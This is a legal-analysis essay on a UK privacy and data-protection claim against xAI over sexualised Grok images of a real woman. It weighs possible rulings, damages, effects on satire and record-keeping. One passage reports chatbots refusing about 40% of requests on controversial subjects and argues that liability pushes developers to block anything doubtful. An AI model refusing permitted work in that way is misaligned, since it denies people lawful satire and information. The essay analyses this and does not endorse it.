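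AI image tools commonly rewrite users' prompts. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 3 in 2023, it said ChatGPT would expand users' requests and remove the names of public figures from them. If a judge treated any rewriting as proof that the developer wrote the request, the ruling would also apply to companies that rewrite requests to make them safer. A fairer test would consider what the software added to the request.

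Like xAI, OpenAI has taken a permissive attitude to adult material, announcing in October 2025 that it planned to allow erotica for verified adults. But a developer can permit sexual fiction and still forbid sexual pictures of real people. The published Grok instructions did not forbid such pictures, and this omission matters more than the words "no restrictions".

Automatic public posting is the feature that rivals are least likely to share.

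Tests of rival products have had mixed results. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every request in the Reuters test of January 2026, but the reporters' warnings about consent were an obvious ground for refusal. In limited tests that WIRED reported in December 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini both turned photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. The companies may have tightened their rules between the two tests, or the results may differ because the requests were different.

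The Reuters sample was also small. Grok received 43 requests in the second round, and a chatbot that refused all 43 could still have a failure rate of up to about 7%. That would be far lower than Grok's 67%, but a popular service that failed that often would produce many unlawful pictures.

Claimants sometimes exaggerate how much xAI differs from its rivals. According to Bloomberg Government, one American complaint alleges that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had filtered its training data as Google and OpenAI do. Filtering may have prevented explicit images, but it is unlikely to have prevented bikini pictures, because a model can learn what a bikini looks like from ordinary holiday photographs and shop catalogues.

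### Five possible outcomes

The likely effects on each kind of developer are as follows. A judgment could combine several of these outcomes, because the video, the bikini pictures and the caricature raise different issues.

| Outcome | Chatbot that posts publicly | Chatbot that returns images privately | Seller of model access | Publisher of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI loses on both grounds | Liable for similar pictures | Exposed on data protection, and perhaps on privacy | Exposed, probably together with its business customer | Little exposure beyond training |
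| xAI loses on data protection alone | Liable, usually for smaller sums | Exposed in much the same way | Exposed if it controls what the model will do | Little exposure beyond training |
| xAI loses only because Grok posted the images | Must check pictures first or stop posting | Little change | Little change, unless it posts the images itself | Little change |
| xAI wins because the images are fictitious | Protected on privacy for implausible pictures | Less protected, because later viewers may be fooled | Less protected, for the same reason | Less protected, but already hard to sue |
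| xAI wins because users are responsible | Protected, except perhaps for details the software added | Largely protected | Largely protected, though its customer may not be | Largely protected |

A loss for xAI on both grounds could still leave developers of private chatbots unsure whether making a sexualised picture is a misuse of private information before anyone else sees it. The judge would not have to decide that question for pictures that @grok had already posted. Other developers might have to wait for a case about pictures that nobody shared, like the South Carolina woman's.

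If xAI lost on data protection alone, the ruling could affect more products, because a company can process a person's photograph without publishing anything. ChatGPT and Gemini process a photograph whenever they edit it. Their developers could lose the argument about prompts, as xAI had, and would then have to show that their safeguards were appropriate. Damages would generally be lower than in a privacy claim, but the court could order changes to the product.

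Companies that sell model access would have to review contracts that call them mere processors. A seller would find that label hard to defend if customers cannot change its rules on which edits the model refuses. If a customer can switch the filters off, the customer should bear more of the responsibility.

A publisher of open weights does not run the model for its users, so the main issue would be training. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that Getty had to drop its training claims because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the UK. The UK GDPR covers more conduct abroad than copyright law does, so training in another country would be a weaker defence to a claim like Asato's.

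A publisher might also be responsible for distributing personal data if the weights contained any. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reports that the High Court found no "copies in the model", but that finding was about copyright. The EU's data protection regulators said in December 2024 that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model.

A ruling based on control would give developers an incentive to publish their models without checks instead of running them as a service. A company that runs its own service and blocks most bad requests could owe damages for those it missed, while a company that published the same model with no checks might owe nothing. The new criminal offence of supplying a generator reduces this incentive only for tools designed to make intimate images.

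If xAI lost only because Grok posted the images, it could comply fairly easily by sending each picture only to the person who asked for it. Most rivals already do this, so the ruling would mainly affect bots on social networks, including those built by businesses that pay for access to another company's model. Software agents that post from a user's own account would be harder to classify, because the user would have authorised the posting in advance.

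This result would help Asato less than its wording suggests. It would have protected her from the pictures that @grok placed under her posts. But a user who got the same picture privately could still upload it, and she would again have to track down an anonymous stranger.

If xAI won because the images are fictitious, the ruling would help its rivals less than they might expect. People who saw a reply from @grok knew that software had made the picture, but a user of a private chatbot can post a realistic picture without saying where it came from, so viewers may well think it is real. Developers would have a new reason to put visible labels on their images, although users can crop these out. The ruling would probably not protect developers from data protection claims.

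A ruling that users are responsible for what they ask for would give developers the widest protection, but its value to other companies would depend on which users it covered. In its statement of 23 November, quoted by Silverman, xAI said that the people who made such images were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". A ruling based on that kind of conduct would protect a company with good filters, but not one whose model produced such images on a simple request.

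Victims would then have to pursue users, and would ask developers for the names and logs needed to identify them. A company that runs a chatbot can often provide these, but the publisher of open weights cannot because it does not know who runs its model. Ministers would also come under pressure to change the law.

### Whether liability would spread to other wrongs

In Slaughter and May's June note on the case, the lawyers Ross Francis-Pike and Amelia Tai say they think a win for Asato could lead to claims over other wrongs. They point to American lawsuits against Google, over allegedly defamatory statements in its AI search summaries, and against OpenAI, over a mass-shooting suspect's alleged use of ChatGPT.

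Defamation is the more plausible of these. If a judge decides that xAI publishes the pictures @grok posts, the same reasoning would probably apply to its text. The argument that users are responsible is also weaker for text. Most users who requested bikini pictures got what they wanted, but someone who asks a chatbot who their neighbour is hasn't asked for a false accusation of fraud.

The requirement of serious harm would still limit such claims in England, because an answer that one person reads in private may cause little harm. A judge in Georgia rejected the radio host Mark Walters' claim against OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false answer had not believed it. xAI makes a similar argument about "reasonable and sensible persons".

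A finding that xAI directly misused Asato's information would add almost nothing to a claim against a developer whose chatbot helped someone plan a violent attack. The user commits the attack himself, so the claimant would normally need to show that the developer was an accessory or had been negligent.

A data protection ruling might apply more widely, even if other areas of law stayed the same, because data protection rules already cover text as well as images. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator that ChatGPT had falsely described a man as the murderer of two of his children. A person in a similar position in England could cite a judgment against xAI and would not have to prove serious harm to their reputation.

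### The worry about satire and art

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has used the term "collateral censorship" for what happens when the law makes one private party liable for another's speech. A company in that position risks full liability for an unlawful picture but gains little from a lawful one, so it has a reason to block anything doubtful.

Developers already restrict satire when it gets in the way of business. Midjourney stopped its users from making pictures of Xi Jinping, although no court had threatened it with damages. Its founder, David Holz, said that access to the tool in China mattered more than the ability to make satire. In early 2024, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama of the Future of Free Speech, a research centre, tested leading chatbots with 140 requests for text on controversial subjects and found that they refused about 40%. Liability would give companies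 another reason to refuse such requests.

The strongest example for this side may be a realistic AI-generated video of Donald Trump undressing in a desert, which *South Park* showed in July 2025. The video was political satire that depended on an invented body, and a filter against undressing real people would have blocked it. The programme's makers had a professional studio, but an amateur satirist with the same idea might have only a public chatbot.

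Danielle Citron and Jonathon Penney argue in *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019) that legal protection against online abuse can also increase speech, because abuse drives women out of public discussion. Asato's experience fits their argument, since users began making pictures of her within a week of her criticising pictures of other women. An MP who expects that response may decide to say nothing, though nobody will count this as censorship.

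Francis-Pike and Tai also expect that liability could push developers to add safeguards before they release a product. The effect on speech would depend on which safeguards they choose. A rule against sexualising real people would block the *South Park* video but little other satire, while a ban on politicians' names would block much more and cost less to build.

The effect on satire would also depend on the legal basis of the ruling. A privacy ruling limited to sexual pictures would leave political cartoons largely unaffected, but a data protection ruling would also cover the kitchen caricature unless the judge explained how far freedom of expression protects it. Cautious companies may restrict such caricatures before a court settles that question. If xAI loses, a ruling based only on posting would restrict artists and satirists least, because they could still make a picture privately and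 take responsibility for publishing it.

### How much the claims could cost

A win for Asato would not immediately entitle thousands of other people to damages, mainly because of *Lloyd v Google* (2021). In that case, Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users without asking each of them. He suggested damages of £750 a person, or about £3 billion in total. The Supreme Court stopped the claim because damages depended on what Google had done with each person's data and how it had harmed them.

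The judges suggested an alternative in which one person represents a whole group to establish that a company broke the law, and the members then claim damages individually. This might suit the Grok images, because questions about xAI's role and safeguards would be the same for many victims. But the first stage produces no money, so it is hard to find anyone to fund it.

A privacy claim would face the same problem. In *Prismall v Google* (2024), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim on behalf of about 1.6 million hospital patients whose records had gone to Google's AI company DeepMind. The patients' circumstances varied too much for the court to assume that each had a good claim. Grok's pictures vary even more, from swimwear to sexual violence.

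An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference this makes. Suppose that 20,000 people in the UK had a good claim against xAI, worth an average of £10,000 each. If one representative could collect for all of them, xAI would owe £200 million. If they had to claim individually and 2% did, it would owe £4 million, plus legal costs that might well exceed the damages. AWO has not published a figure that would help improve these guesses.

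SpaceX's filings do not give a better estimate. In the June document, SpaceX described Baltimore's lawsuit and two proposed class actions over Grok's images, and said it would defend itself "vigorously". By 31 March, before Asato sued, it had set aside $399 million for litigation losses that it considered probable and could reasonably estimate. That sum covers the whole group's litigation, and SpaceX did not say how much of it, if any, was for Grok.

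The $530 million reserve that SpaceX disclosed in May was the total at the end of December, according to the WIRED article *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The reserve therefore fell by $131 million, to $399 million, over the next three months, when people filed the first lawsuits over Grok's images. SpaceX may have paid unrelated claims or lowered its estimate for them, so neither total is a forecast of what the images will cost.

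Regulators could cost xAI far more than individual claimants could. SpaceX had revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If that rate continued for a year and regulators counted the whole group's revenue, the Information Commissioner's maximum fine would be about $750 million and Ofcom's about $1.9 billion. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported in April that SpaceX had also warned that investigations could lead to "loss of access to certain markets", but companies have to disclose such risks even if they do not expect them to happen.

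A small developer might owe little in damages but be unable to afford a three-year trial, so it could remove image editing after the first lawyer's letter.

### The records a developer would need

A developer that has to show that it complied with data protection law will find it hard to reconstruct its reasons two years later. If its product is likely to put people at high risk, it must also assess the risks before it starts using their data, and an assessment written after a scandal would be poor evidence of care.

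For an image generator, the most useful records would be:

- the risk assessment, with the misuse that staff predicted and the alternatives they rejected;
- every version of the system prompt, with the dates on which the company used it and the products it applied to;
- test results for each filter before and after a change, including how many lawful requests it blocked;
- the name of whoever approved a weaker filter or a public default, and the reasons given at the time;
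- the user's request, the rewritten request and the result for any disputed picture;
- complaints, and what the company did about each one.

In Asato's case, the dated system prompts and the rewritten requests matter most. If xAI has neither, the judge may draw conclusions from that.

These records can also hurt the company that keeps them. An engineer's warning that users will undress strangers in images would be damaging if managers released the feature unchanged the next day. SpaceX's filing could be used this way. According to WIRED, the company warned investors that "Spicy" mode and another mode with fewer safety filters could bring regulatory scrutiny and harm its reputation. SpaceX published that warning months after the pictures of Asato were made, so it does not prove what xAI knew in January, but someone depicted in pictures made this autumn could cite it.

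A developer cannot lawfully keep every user request indefinitely, because requests are often personal data. It could delete ordinary requests after a short period and keep those that its filters flagged or that drew complaints. But if no filter caught a harmful picture and its subject discovered it a year later, the developer would already have deleted the request.

A company that sells model access would also need to record which safeguards each customer could change. A publisher of open weights doesn't receive users' requests, so its evidence would have to come from before the release. It could show how it filtered the training pictures, what its testers were able to produce, and why it judged the model safe enough to publish, knowing that it could not withdraw it later.
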